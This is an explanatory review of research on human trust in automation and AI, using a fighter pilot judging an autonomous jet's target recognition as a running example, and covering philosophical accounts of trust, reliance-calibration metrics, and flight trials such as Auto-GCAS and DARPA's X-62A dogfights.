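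Andrew Kirton raises an objection to Hawley that has particular force in military life. He describes a navy veteran whose ship sank, leaving the enlisted men struggling in the water while the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it. If Kirton is right, trusting someone's judgement can include trusting them to know when to break a rule. A machine that always kept its commitments would have failed the veteran in the same way. *Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (Kelsall, 2024) keeps the idea of commitment but denies that trust is a form of reliance.

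On most of these accounts, nobody can trust a jet. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI has no emotions and can't be held responsible, so it fails both the accounts that require goodwill and those that require obligations. It meets only the "rational" account, in which trust is a calculation about what will happen, and Ryan calls that reliance. He also warns that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. But Karen Jones, who defended a goodwill account in 1996, held that agents can be trusted, "natural or artificial", although machinery can only be relied on. She counted firms and government bodies as having wills. Roff and Danks find it hard to settle whether an autonomous jet is machinery or an artificial agent.

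Ryan's warning matters in practice even to someone who rejects his definition. Suppose the jet's software mistakes a bus for a launcher and the pilot approves the strike. She might reasonably feel betrayed by the testers who certified the software or the commander who told her it was ready, because they made commitments to her. Her attitude to the jet can combine a belief about what it will do with trust in the people who vouched for it. Lee and See's definition covers both, and it requires no commitment from the jet. In 2022 RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly defined trust in military AI by people's expectations of its behaviour, leaving out intention and morality.

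### Is all trust prediction?

Some theorists hold what Jones calls "risk-assessment views", on which trust is only an estimate of risk. On such a view, the pilot trusts her human wingman and her jet in the same sense, because she expects each to do what she needs. The two cases differ only in what she predicts and what evidence she uses. She predicts the jet's next turn from its previous turns, and her wingman's choice in an ambush from what she knows of his priorities.

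Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, supports part of this view. He treats understanding a machine as close to being able to predict it, since someone who knows how it works can tell what it will do. If so, knowing why a machine acts as it does is valuable because it helps a person predict its behaviour in cases she hasn't seen.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the jet's target software comes in one of two versions, and the pilot thinks each equally likely. The careful version usually withholds a strike proposal when there are people near the vehicle. The careless version takes no account of people. After any flight, she should update her odds by the rule

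odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if careful ÷ chance of the result if careless).

Over empty desert, the two versions behave identically, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are still even after a hundred flights. Suppose that near a crowd the careful version withholds its proposal 90 percent of the time, and the careless one does so 10 percent of the time because it sometimes fails to detect the launcher. One withheld proposal there raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so she should be 90 percent confident that the software is careful. Her estimate of the chance that it will hold back near the next crowd rises from 50 percent to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent.

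She therefore learns more from one informative flight than from a hundred uninformative ones. But she would have to know the launcher was there, because a withheld proposal looks the same on her display as an empty road. Testers can arrange this by placing the vehicle themselves. The problem is also too easy in this example, because she has only two possibilities to consider. The passenger in Danks's car, by contrast, wouldn't have thought to ask whether the car treated a ball as a sign of a child.

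The calculation also applies to human teammates, whom people do trust on their records. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) describes how people usually judge a stranger by competence first, because they can't yet know whether the stranger means well, and infer integrity from consistent behaviour over time. A wingman's neat turns are no better evidence about his choice of targets than the jet's turns are about its choice. But the pilot knows more about the wingman before she sees him fly. He is human, he went through similar training, and he presumably doesn't want to kill bystanders, so she has far fewer possibilities to rule out. These assumptions can be wrong about a particular person, but they give her a better starting point than she has with the jet.

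She can also know something about a machine's goals. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) propose that designers, testers and users share information about a system's goals, its intentions towards people, its limits and the analysis behind its decisions. Testers would then check in varied scenarios whether the system keeps to the principles its designers gave it. These tests are needed because a system may not behave as its stated goals suggest, especially if it has learned from data. The jet's designers might state in its documentation that it avoids harming civilians, but its software may have learned to recognise civilians only in daylight.

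The prediction view therefore accounts for much of the difference between trust in judgement and trust in behaviour, and it explains why the boundary is blurred. It leaves out the difference between what someone will do and what they are obliged to do. A pilot may be sure enough that an enemy will chase a decoy to stake her life on it, but nobody would say that she trusts him. When she decides whether to approve a target, her estimate of what the software gets right matters more than whether it could betray her. But obligation matters when people decide who should make the choice and who should answer for it. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes varying a robot's autonomy so that people can take responsibility where a situation calls for a value judgement. People then need to trust the robot's judgement less, but only if the robot or its operator can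 recognise such a situation in time.

### Experiments with human and automated partners

These arguments concern what people have reason to trust, while experiments have tested how people respond to a partner they believe is a person or a machine. In *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) reviewed the early work and found that people tend to apply the norms of dealing with other people to "intelligent machines", but with some differences. According to Lyons and colleagues' summary, one difference is that people tolerate errors less from machines, which Dietvorst's forecasting experiments also found. People also expect more of machines at the start and see them as unchanging, whereas they see humans as variable. They judge machines by performance and people by relationships, a distinction similar to Roff and Danks's.

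Newer evidence casts doubt on the claims about expectations and forgiveness. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2024), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that the advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect, then contained errors, then became perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and then recovered, and participants forgave all three advisers to a similar extent. Whether a study finds that people trust machines more or less than humans therefore depends on which humans the researchers chose. A fighter pilot would compare her jet with a trained wingman, so the expert is the more relevant comparison.

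Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They reviewed 162 studies in which a human and an artificial partner performed equally well. They expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Negative figures mean the artificial partner scored lower.

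| Response to the partner | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported in ratings | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Capacity for intentional action | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |

People relied on artificial partners about as much as on human ones, but saw them as less competent, less responsible and much less able to act on intentions. The evidence that people treat the two equally is strong for behaviour but ambiguous for trust ratings, which varied greatly between studies and may be slightly lower for machines. One explanation is that people can trust machines and humans equally for different reasons, such as a machine's results and a person's intentions. The averages can't confirm this, because different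 studies measured different responses.

Some of the gaps may partly reflect how researchers ran the studies. In online studies that asked people to imagine a partner, participants assigned much less responsibility to machines than to humans (−0.63). In laboratory studies with live interaction, the gap was −0.19 and not statistically significant, but there were only three such studies. In some of the reviewed studies, a hidden person controlled the "machine". These studies can show how people respond when they believe a partner is artificial, but not whether people are right to trust a real system in a new situation.

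The same pattern appeared in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), an experiment in which people contributed to a group. Participants perceived similar levels of trust and fairness whether a teammate was labelled "human" or "AI". They considered the AI trustworthy and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Those who trusted it more also contributed more. In this task, at least, people didn't need to see the AI as a full teammate to cooperate with it.

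People who trust an automated tool and a human equally on average can still prefer one when the two disagree. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool recommended one route and a human recommended another. People trusted the automation less as their workload rose, and trusted the human more as they perceived more risk.

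People's preference for human judgement is clearer for moral decisions. Lyons and colleagues cite research by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred human decision-makers for moral choices in driving, medicine and war because they thought humans have more of the experience and agency such choices need. That preference could lead a pilot to reject a good proposal from her jet, or to accept a bad one from her wingman because she assumes he has thought about the people beside the road.

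## How can one tell whether trust is deserved?

A pilot who approves her wingman's bad proposal and rejects her jet's good one has trusted the wrong adviser. To detect this, a researcher has to measure both how much she trusts each adviser and how well each one performs. Trust is difficult to measure because it is an attitude, which researchers can only infer from what people say, what they do and how their bodies react. Performance is also difficult to measure if, for example, the proposals concern a vehicle that nobody ever identifies.

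### Questions, actions and bodily signals

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review from George Mason University and the US Air Force Academy, found thirty measures in use. Sixteen were questionnaires or other self-reports, nine recorded behaviour, and the rest recorded bodily signals.

The most direct method is to ask people about their trust in a questionnaire. The most widely cited questionnaire is a checklist of twelve statements that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, but later work found that it biases answers towards trust. Even more often, researchers write their own questions, typically a single item about how much a person trusts the system, without first testing whether it measures trust. Answering questions also interrupts the task, so researchers tend to ask rarely or wait until the end, when a pilot may have forgotten that she briefly stopped trusting the jet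 in a dust storm.

People's answers also predict their behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) even relied on AI more than on human experts while trusting it less, apparently because approaching a person was socially harder.

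Researchers can avoid this gap by recording behaviour, such as how often people accept a recommendation, check it, or take over from the machine. They can do this throughout a task without interrupting it. But trust is not the only cause of these actions. A busy operator may have no time to question advice, and people rely on themselves more when the risk is high. Response times are also ambiguous. Researchers treat both quick acceptance of advice and a slow response to an alarm as signs of trust, the latter because an operator who trusts the machine may not be ready to step in. Counting checks can also mislead, since the hourly position checks on the *Royal Majesty* would have looked like healthy caution even though they all depended on the same GPS.

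Bodily signals include heart rate, sweating, brain activity and gaze. *In the user's eyes we find trust* (2023) describes a plan to record how long people looked at a robot arm in a game, with the expectation that people with low trust would look around in a more scattered way. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, proposed tracking a pilot's heart rate, skin response and eyes while software flew a dogfight. Such signals are continuous and hard to fake, but hard to interpret. A pilot's heart may race because she doubts the software or because an enemy is behind her. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) relays advice to call behavioural and bodily measures "trust-related", since they may not fully represent trust.

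Combining methods helps, partly because a disagreement between them is informative. If a pilot says she distrusts the jet's target recognition but approves everything it proposes, she may be overloaded.

### What a single score hides

Suppose one pilot rates her trust in the jet's flying at 9 out of 10 and her trust in its choice of targets at 3, while another rates both at 6. Both pilots average 6, so a researcher who sees only the average can't tell that the first pilot trusts the jet's flying much more than its choice of targets.

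The questionnaire that Beltrão and colleagues studied has a similar problem. It averages nine items on competence, benevolence, risk and legal or other safeguards into one trust score. Someone who thinks police facial recognition is accurate but dangerous could therefore get the same score as someone who thinks it is inaccurate but harmless.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. Many of the questionnaires distinguished trust in a system's performance from trust in how it works and what it is for, but few researchers analysed these kinds of trust separately. Two teams that did found that the same intervention affected them differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, trust in the system's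 competence was the only kind that predicted reliance.

These questionnaires separate people's reasons for trusting a system but don't measure their trust in each of its functions. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask about each function, for example how much the pilot trusts the jet to identify vehicles near a town.

### Varying the machine's reliability

The usual way to test calibration is to change how reliable a system is and see whether people's trust and reliance change with it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe several such designs. Chen and colleagues gave people systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. De Visser and colleagues let each person use one system whose reliability fell from 100 percent to 67, then 50, then 0. Pop and colleagues had three groups end with a system that was 80 percent reliable. Its reliability had fallen to that level for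 one group, risen to it for another and stayed the same for the third, which can show how earlier performance affects trust in the same machine.

Most researchers then check whether people trust the more reliable system more. This is a weak test, because people pass it if they rate a system that is right 60 percent of the time at 85 and one that is right 90 percent of the time at 95, although they overtrust both. Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, but this can also mislead. If people rate systems that are right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time at 95, 96, 97 and 98, the correlation is perfect, even though the ratings hardly change and are all too high.

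A third method compares people's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking the images themselves or by delegating them to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images people should delegate. In their example, delegating 18 images would indicate overtrust and delegating 10 would indicate too little trust. This method gives the direction and size of the error, although someone might delegate more images to save effort. Only 18 of the 96 papers included a measure of this kind.

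The best reliance doesn't rise in step with reliability. Suppose the jet's software identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly, the pilot identifies 70 percent correctly on her own, and she can't tell which of the software's answers are wrong. Her trust is calibrated if she expects the software to be right 80 percent of the time, but she shouldn't follow it only 80 percent of the time. If she always follows it, she will be right in 80 percent of cases. If she follows it in a random four cases out of five and uses her own judgement in the rest, she will be right in

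0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78 percent.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that when people cannot detect a machine's errors, they should always rely on it if it performs better than they do on average, and never if it performs worse. As the machine becomes more reliable, trust should therefore rise gradually, while reliance should switch from never to always once the machine outperforms them.

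Taylor uses a definition of overtrust, from Okamura and Yamada, that takes the person's own skill into account. A user overtrusts a machine if she thinks it is better than she is when it is actually worse, and undertrusts it in the opposite case. By this definition, a pilot who is right 70 percent of the time and thinks the 80 percent software is right 95 percent of the time does not overtrust it, because she is right to leave the task to it, although she would be well above the diagonal on Lee and See's graph. Okamura and Yamada's definition is useful for deciding who should do a task now, but it doesn't count a mistaken belief that could do harm later. If the software's accuracy falls to 60 percent near a town and the pilot doesn't notice, her belief will lead her to rely on it when she shouldn't.

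### Following the machine in the right cases

People can do better than always or never if the machine's errors have a pattern. A pilot who knows that the software confuses crane lorries with launchers can reject some of its mistakes and accept the rest of its advice. To measure this ability, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer alone, then show them the machine's advice and let them change their answer. They count only the cases in which the person and the machine disagreed at first, and calculate two rates:

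relative AI reliance = correct switches to the machine's answer ÷ all cases where the machine was right and the person was wrong

relative self-reliance = correct answers the person kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the machine was wrong

Suppose two pilots, Ruiz and Holt, each judge whether 100 vehicles are launchers. The software classifies 70 of them correctly, and each pilot alone classifies 60 correctly. When a pilot and the software agree, the pilot keeps the answer.

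| | Cases | Ruiz follows the software | Holt follows the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Software right, pilot wrong | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Software wrong, pilot right | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Both wrong at first | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Both pilots end up with the software's answer 75 times, so a researcher who counted only agreement would conclude that they rely on it equally. But Ruiz switches to the software's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where she should (80 percent) and keeps her own in 19 of the 20 where she should (95 percent). Holt's rates are both 50 percent, no better than chance. Ruiz finishes with 83 correct answers and Holt with 65, fewer than the software would get alone. Both could correctly say that the software is right 70 percent of the time, so they could be equally well calibrated on average.

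Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They warn that an intervention can improve accuracy just by making people follow a good system more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such an effect. Adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent) than without (40.0 percent).

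Researchers need both of Schemmer's rates because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at switching to correct advice than explanations that listed the features behind it. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

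Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the machine agree, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the machine or on herself. That is reasonable for measuring how well she tells good advice from bad, but it omits some dangerous errors. Ruiz accepts 11 of the software's 30 wrong answers, and in ten of those cases she had made the same mistake herself. These ten could be the worst in practice, because no disagreement prompts anyone to look again.

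The two-step test is also limited because it requires a first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people at work often see a machine's advice before they have formed a view, and that people who have already answered may cling to their answer. A pilot would probably see the jet's proposal before she had looked at the vehicle, so her scores in the test might not predict what she does in flight.

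### The gap between trust and appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI in the right cases. Ten counted how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, ten used Schemmer's approach, and two measured whether the advice moved people towards better or worse decisions. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, someone may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

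The experiments provide limited evidence about how experts use these systems. Twenty of the 22 used novices, seven used simulated AI, and most tested people only briefly, on tasks such as classifying birds or hotel reviews. A pilot who has flown with her jet for a season has had far more chance to learn its errors than most of these participants had.

One obvious way to improve calibration is to tell people about a system's weaknesses. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each judged 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most.

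Each participant first received one of five introductions. One contained no examples. Three contained two example predictions, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last used the mixed pair and also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. The researchers also divided the cases into five sets, which differed in how well the AI performed. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance.

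Showing the limitations had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed the calibration of people's case-by-case trust only when compared with the introduction that had no examples, and only on three of the six performance measures. It had no reliable effect on calibration measured with a 30-item trust questionnaire. The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because participants didn't know the correct diagnoses and so couldn't learn which predictions had been wrong.

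The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was, while the introduction added about 3 percent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience of a system matters more than what they hear about it beforehand, but their figures support this only weakly. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance, so it would vary between sets even if everyone rated every prediction 70. The sets explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Much of the 31 percent may therefore reflect differences in the AI's performance that people didn't respond to.

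The participants also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. They rated the three separately, but the correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Because participants never had to act on the predictions, the study can't show whether a warning about limitations improves reliance.

### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

All these tests assume that a person decides well when they rely on a machine as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption suits only some decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. We can conclude little about whether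 she decided well from the fact that the tool she trusted was correct.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world from large-world problems. In a small-world problem, such as finding the shorter path, the options and possible outcomes are known, and the probabilities are at least knowable. In a large-world problem, people may not know what could happen, which options they have or even what they want. Calibrating trust requires a fixed question, a correct answer to check the machine against, and a standard that stays the same. Large-world problems may have none of these, and an AI system can change the standard by changing what its user wants. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in defining and scoring appropriate reliance among people who seek health information from AI.

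They also argue that following a machine's advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. They want AI systems to help people work out their goals and choose a strategy, as well as recommend an option. A pilot could similarly ask for another pass over the road or refer the strike to her commander, but an experiment that only lets her approve or reject the target would not record either choice.

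This is a good objection to using calibration as the only measure of a decision. It is a weaker reason to give up calibration altogether, and Benk and Sokol still accept it for well-defined problems. Large-world decisions usually contain small-world questions. Whether to attack the vehicle may have no agreed answer, but whether it is a launcher does. The pilot needs to know how reliably the software identifies launchers to decide whether another pass is worth the time.

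The hiker's accident can also be seen as a failure of functional specificity. The tool deserved her trust about distance, but she relied on it to choose a path in a storm. If she had trusted it only about distance, she would still have had to think about shelter. Benk and Sokol could correctly reply that calibrating her trust wouldn't have prompted her to think about shelter. That is a reason to judge how people frame a decision as well as how far they trust the advice, but doing so is hard. Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after her injury, however well she had reasoned.

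Where there is no agreed answer, researchers can test whether people understand a system well enough to predict what it will do. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that examined whether people could learn to make such predictions. A tester could describe a launcher parked beside a crowd, ask the pilot whether the jet would propose a strike, and then run the software to check her answer. This would test part of her trust in its judgement without settling whether the strike would be right, though she would still have to decide whether she agreed with the software's choice.

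## What have pilots' trials with autonomous aircraft shown?

For years, F-16 pilots have flown with a system that can take control of the aircraft from them, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS). Its only function is to stop a working aircraft from hitting the ground because its pilot has blacked out, become disoriented or stared too long at a target. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

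### Taking over at the last moment

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of 2017 slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance" from pilots to a system that engineers had been developing since at least 1983. By 2017 the system had four confirmed saves.

One reason for caution was the risk of nuisance activations, in which the system takes over from a pilot who doesn't need help. Suppose a jet is diving at 500 feet per second. If the system pulls up one second earlier, it gains 500 feet of margin, but it also takes over from every pilot who was going to pull up during that second. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so an early setting would interrupt them often, while a later one would leave less room for error.

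A 2015 case study of the test pilots found that their trust depended on the designers getting this right, on whether the jet pulled up as a pilot would choose to, and on training that let pilots see for themselves that the system was reliable. Danks worried that passengers in self-driving cars wrongly assume the machine thinks as they do. By making the jet pull up much as a pilot would, the designers made that assumption roughly true for this one manoeuvre.

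Researchers then studied the system in ordinary squadrons. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust would develop, starting with visits to Hill Air Force Base in Utah. According to slides from the National Academies, the work ran from 2015 to 2018 and sampled about 500 F-16 pilots through interviews and surveys. That sample is far larger than in any of the flight experiments below.

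According to slides published by ASASI, trust grew because of surveys and interviews with pilots, the system's visibility, its transparent design and repeated improvements. These explanations are plausible, but no squadron flew with an opaque version for comparison, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The saves may also have increased trust. There had been only four by 2017, so nearly every pilot knew of them from other people, which fits Lee and See's point that beliefs about a machine can come from gossip as well as experience.

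Pilots can usually judge afterwards whether an Auto-GCAS activation was justified, because they can tell whether there was a hillside in front of the jet. They also know what the system is for and share that goal. Neither is true of a proposal to strike a vehicle beside a road. Auto-GCAS therefore shows that sceptical pilots can come to trust a machine with their lives when it does one thing and they can check the results. It is weak evidence that they would, or should, trust a machine to choose targets.

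### Why DARPA chose dogfighting

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, wanted pilots to trust machines with a harder kind of flying. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, software flies the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other. DARPA's *ACE* presents dogfighting as an entry point to more complex cooperation between people and machines. The agency reasons that a pilot must be able to trust software in a dogfight before moving on to fights at longer range and with more aircraft.

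The programme leaves higher-level decisions to a person, who may plan the engagement, select and rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the software handles the manoeuvring and tactics of each fight. The pilot becomes a mission commander who directs her own aircraft and several uncrewed ones.

Dogfighting is a sensible first test under this plan because the flying is very hard and the results are quick and visible. But it does little to test the machine's judgement about whom to fight. There is only one, known opponent, so software can win every dogfight without ever having to decide whether an aircraft is hostile.

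DARPA also set out to measure, calibrate, increase and predict trust. Increasing trust conflicts with calibrating it if pilots already trust the software too much. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes how SoarTech, a software company, led the first phase of the trust research with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory and two defence firms. SoarTech recorded the AI's state as well as the human's trust, both of which are needed to test calibration.

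### The X-62A flights

In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested the software in the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental software, against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in flight.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disconnect the AI with an independent switch, but never had to during the dogfights.

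These flights are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft without alarming the safety pilots whose job is to stop it. Previously, the risk had kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems. The safety pilots also had strong reasons to step in early, since a second is little time to notice and correct a mistake.

The software's reliability is much harder to judge. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. If one unchanging system had flown all 21 without a failure, the calculation used earlier for the jet's turns would still allow a failure rate of up to about 13 percent. But the X-62A's software kept changing. If the last version flew only twice, without a failure, the same calculation would allow a failure rate of up to 78 percent for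 that version.

That figure is too pessimistic if most of the software stayed the same or if the changes were corrections, because the earlier flights would then be some evidence about the last version. Engineers who know what each change affected could work out how much of the record carries over, but a pilot who is told only that there were 21 flights can't. The safety pilots' restraint also applies only to the dogfights, and there may not have been 21 of those.

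A safety pilot disconnects the AI because it is about to do something dangerous, not because it has chosen poor tactics. A flight without a takeover is therefore evidence of safety rather than success, and a pilot deciding whether to hand over a real fight would also want to know how often the software won.

Officials drew broader conclusions from the flights. Col. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said the team had shown that "this can be executed safely and responsibly". The flights support only the claim about safety, and only for those flights, which had a safety pilot aboard. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the lessons applied to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". That may well be true of lessons about how to test such software. But a pilot who took him to mean that good dogfighting is evidence of good target selection would be making the mistake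 Lee and See call low functional specificity.

### Measuring trust while the pilot does something else

The safety pilots in the X-62A were there to watch the AI, whereas the mission commander in DARPA's plan has other work to do. If she doubts the AI's flying, she will keep looking up to check it, so the amount of other work she gets done is partly a measure of her trust.

The Test Pilot School funded a live-flight study, published in 2022, in which nine evaluation pilots took part in nine combat scenarios. In each scenario, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored the agent and carried out a mission manager's task. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and task performance.

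They identified three possible indicators of trust that they could measure during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's workload. They checked these against conventional trust ratings, but left it to later work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Detecting falling trust is useful, but without that distinction a cockpit system can't determine whether to reassure the pilot or leave her worried.

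Nine pilots is also a small sample for validating a measure. Across nine pilots, the correlation between an indicator and a trust rating has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Repeating scenarios gives more data on each pilot but doesn't increase the number of pilots being compared.

Workload is the hardest of the three indicators to interpret. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examined how workload responds to different phases of combat manoeuvring while an autonomous pilot flies. The phase matters because a pilot who is too busy to check the autonomy could look the same in eye-tracking data as one who trusts it.

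### Telling pilots where to look

A pilot who trusts the software's flying still has to decide how often to check it. If an error can be corrected only within four seconds and a glance outside takes one second, a pilot who looks up every ten seconds spends 10 percent of her time checking and catches about 40 percent of errors in time. Looking up every four seconds would catch them all but take 25 percent of her time. Which is better depends on how often the software makes such errors and what she neglects while checking.

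Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for managing this division of attention. During live combat manoeuvres, pilots did combat-related tasks other than flying, with and without the system. The researchers measured eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. Task performance and trust were higher with the system on, and workload was lower.

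Of the three changes, the rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. The experiment also only simulated the autonomous agents' control of the aircraft, so the results show how pilots respond when they believe software is flying, but not whether real software would have deserved the extra trust.

An attention system also gives the pilot a second machine to trust. If it keeps directing her gaze to the right place for months, she may stop checking on her own, and then its failures become as dangerous as the autopilot's. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* similarly relied on an alarm that was supposed to signal when they should look.

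While these studies cover short periods of flying, Wang et al. (2025) reviewed over 200 hours of flight tests between 2021 and 2023 of an optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a human at the controls. They used existing models of trust to explain how it formed, held steady or declined over the campaign. One model separates a person's general tendency to trust from the effects of the situation and of experience. Because they applied the models to trends in normal autonomous operations, the work is more useful for illustrating how trust might change than for testing which model is right.

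### When one drone in four is unreliable

A mission commander also has to judge how much to trust each aircraft. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulator experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, monitored four drones. Each pilot flew six scenarios. One drone made errors in four of them, and all the drones worked perfectly in the other two.

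The unreliable drone raised the pilots' workload but did not lower their trust in the other three. Muir and Moray similarly found that distrust of one component in a milk plant did not spread to an independent one. The result is encouraging, because a pilot who stopped trusting all four drones after one failed would lose the use of three good aircraft. However, the experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a small drop in trust, and its author has called for replication.

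This is of limited help to the pilot with the roadside target. She has to separate her trust in a single jet's flying from her trust in its target recognition, which may be harder than separating her trust in two aircraft. In the milk plant, distrust did spread between functions of the same component.

### Five possible targets and a confidence score

In the trial closest to that pilot's problem, Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, asked 28 people to fly an F-16 simulator and direct four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and half had little or no flying experience. Both researchers work for CAE, which makes simulators and paid for the study.

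Participants had to find and destroy enemy air defences. Each of four missions lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five possible targets, some of them decoys. The software combined the data from the aircraft's sensors into a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent, and participants were to treat a score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the combined score against the readings from each aircraft. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

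The experimenters controlled whether the scores were accurate. They also varied the workload by making some nearby fishing boats turn hostile, so that participants had to steer around them. Throughout each mission, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which blinked if they went 45 seconds without a rating.

Trust averaged 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in missions with bad or initially bad ones. This large difference shows that people can adjust their trust in a machine's recommendations within minutes. But they could do so because the simulator kept showing them the truth, whereas the pilot may never learn the truth about the vehicle by the road.

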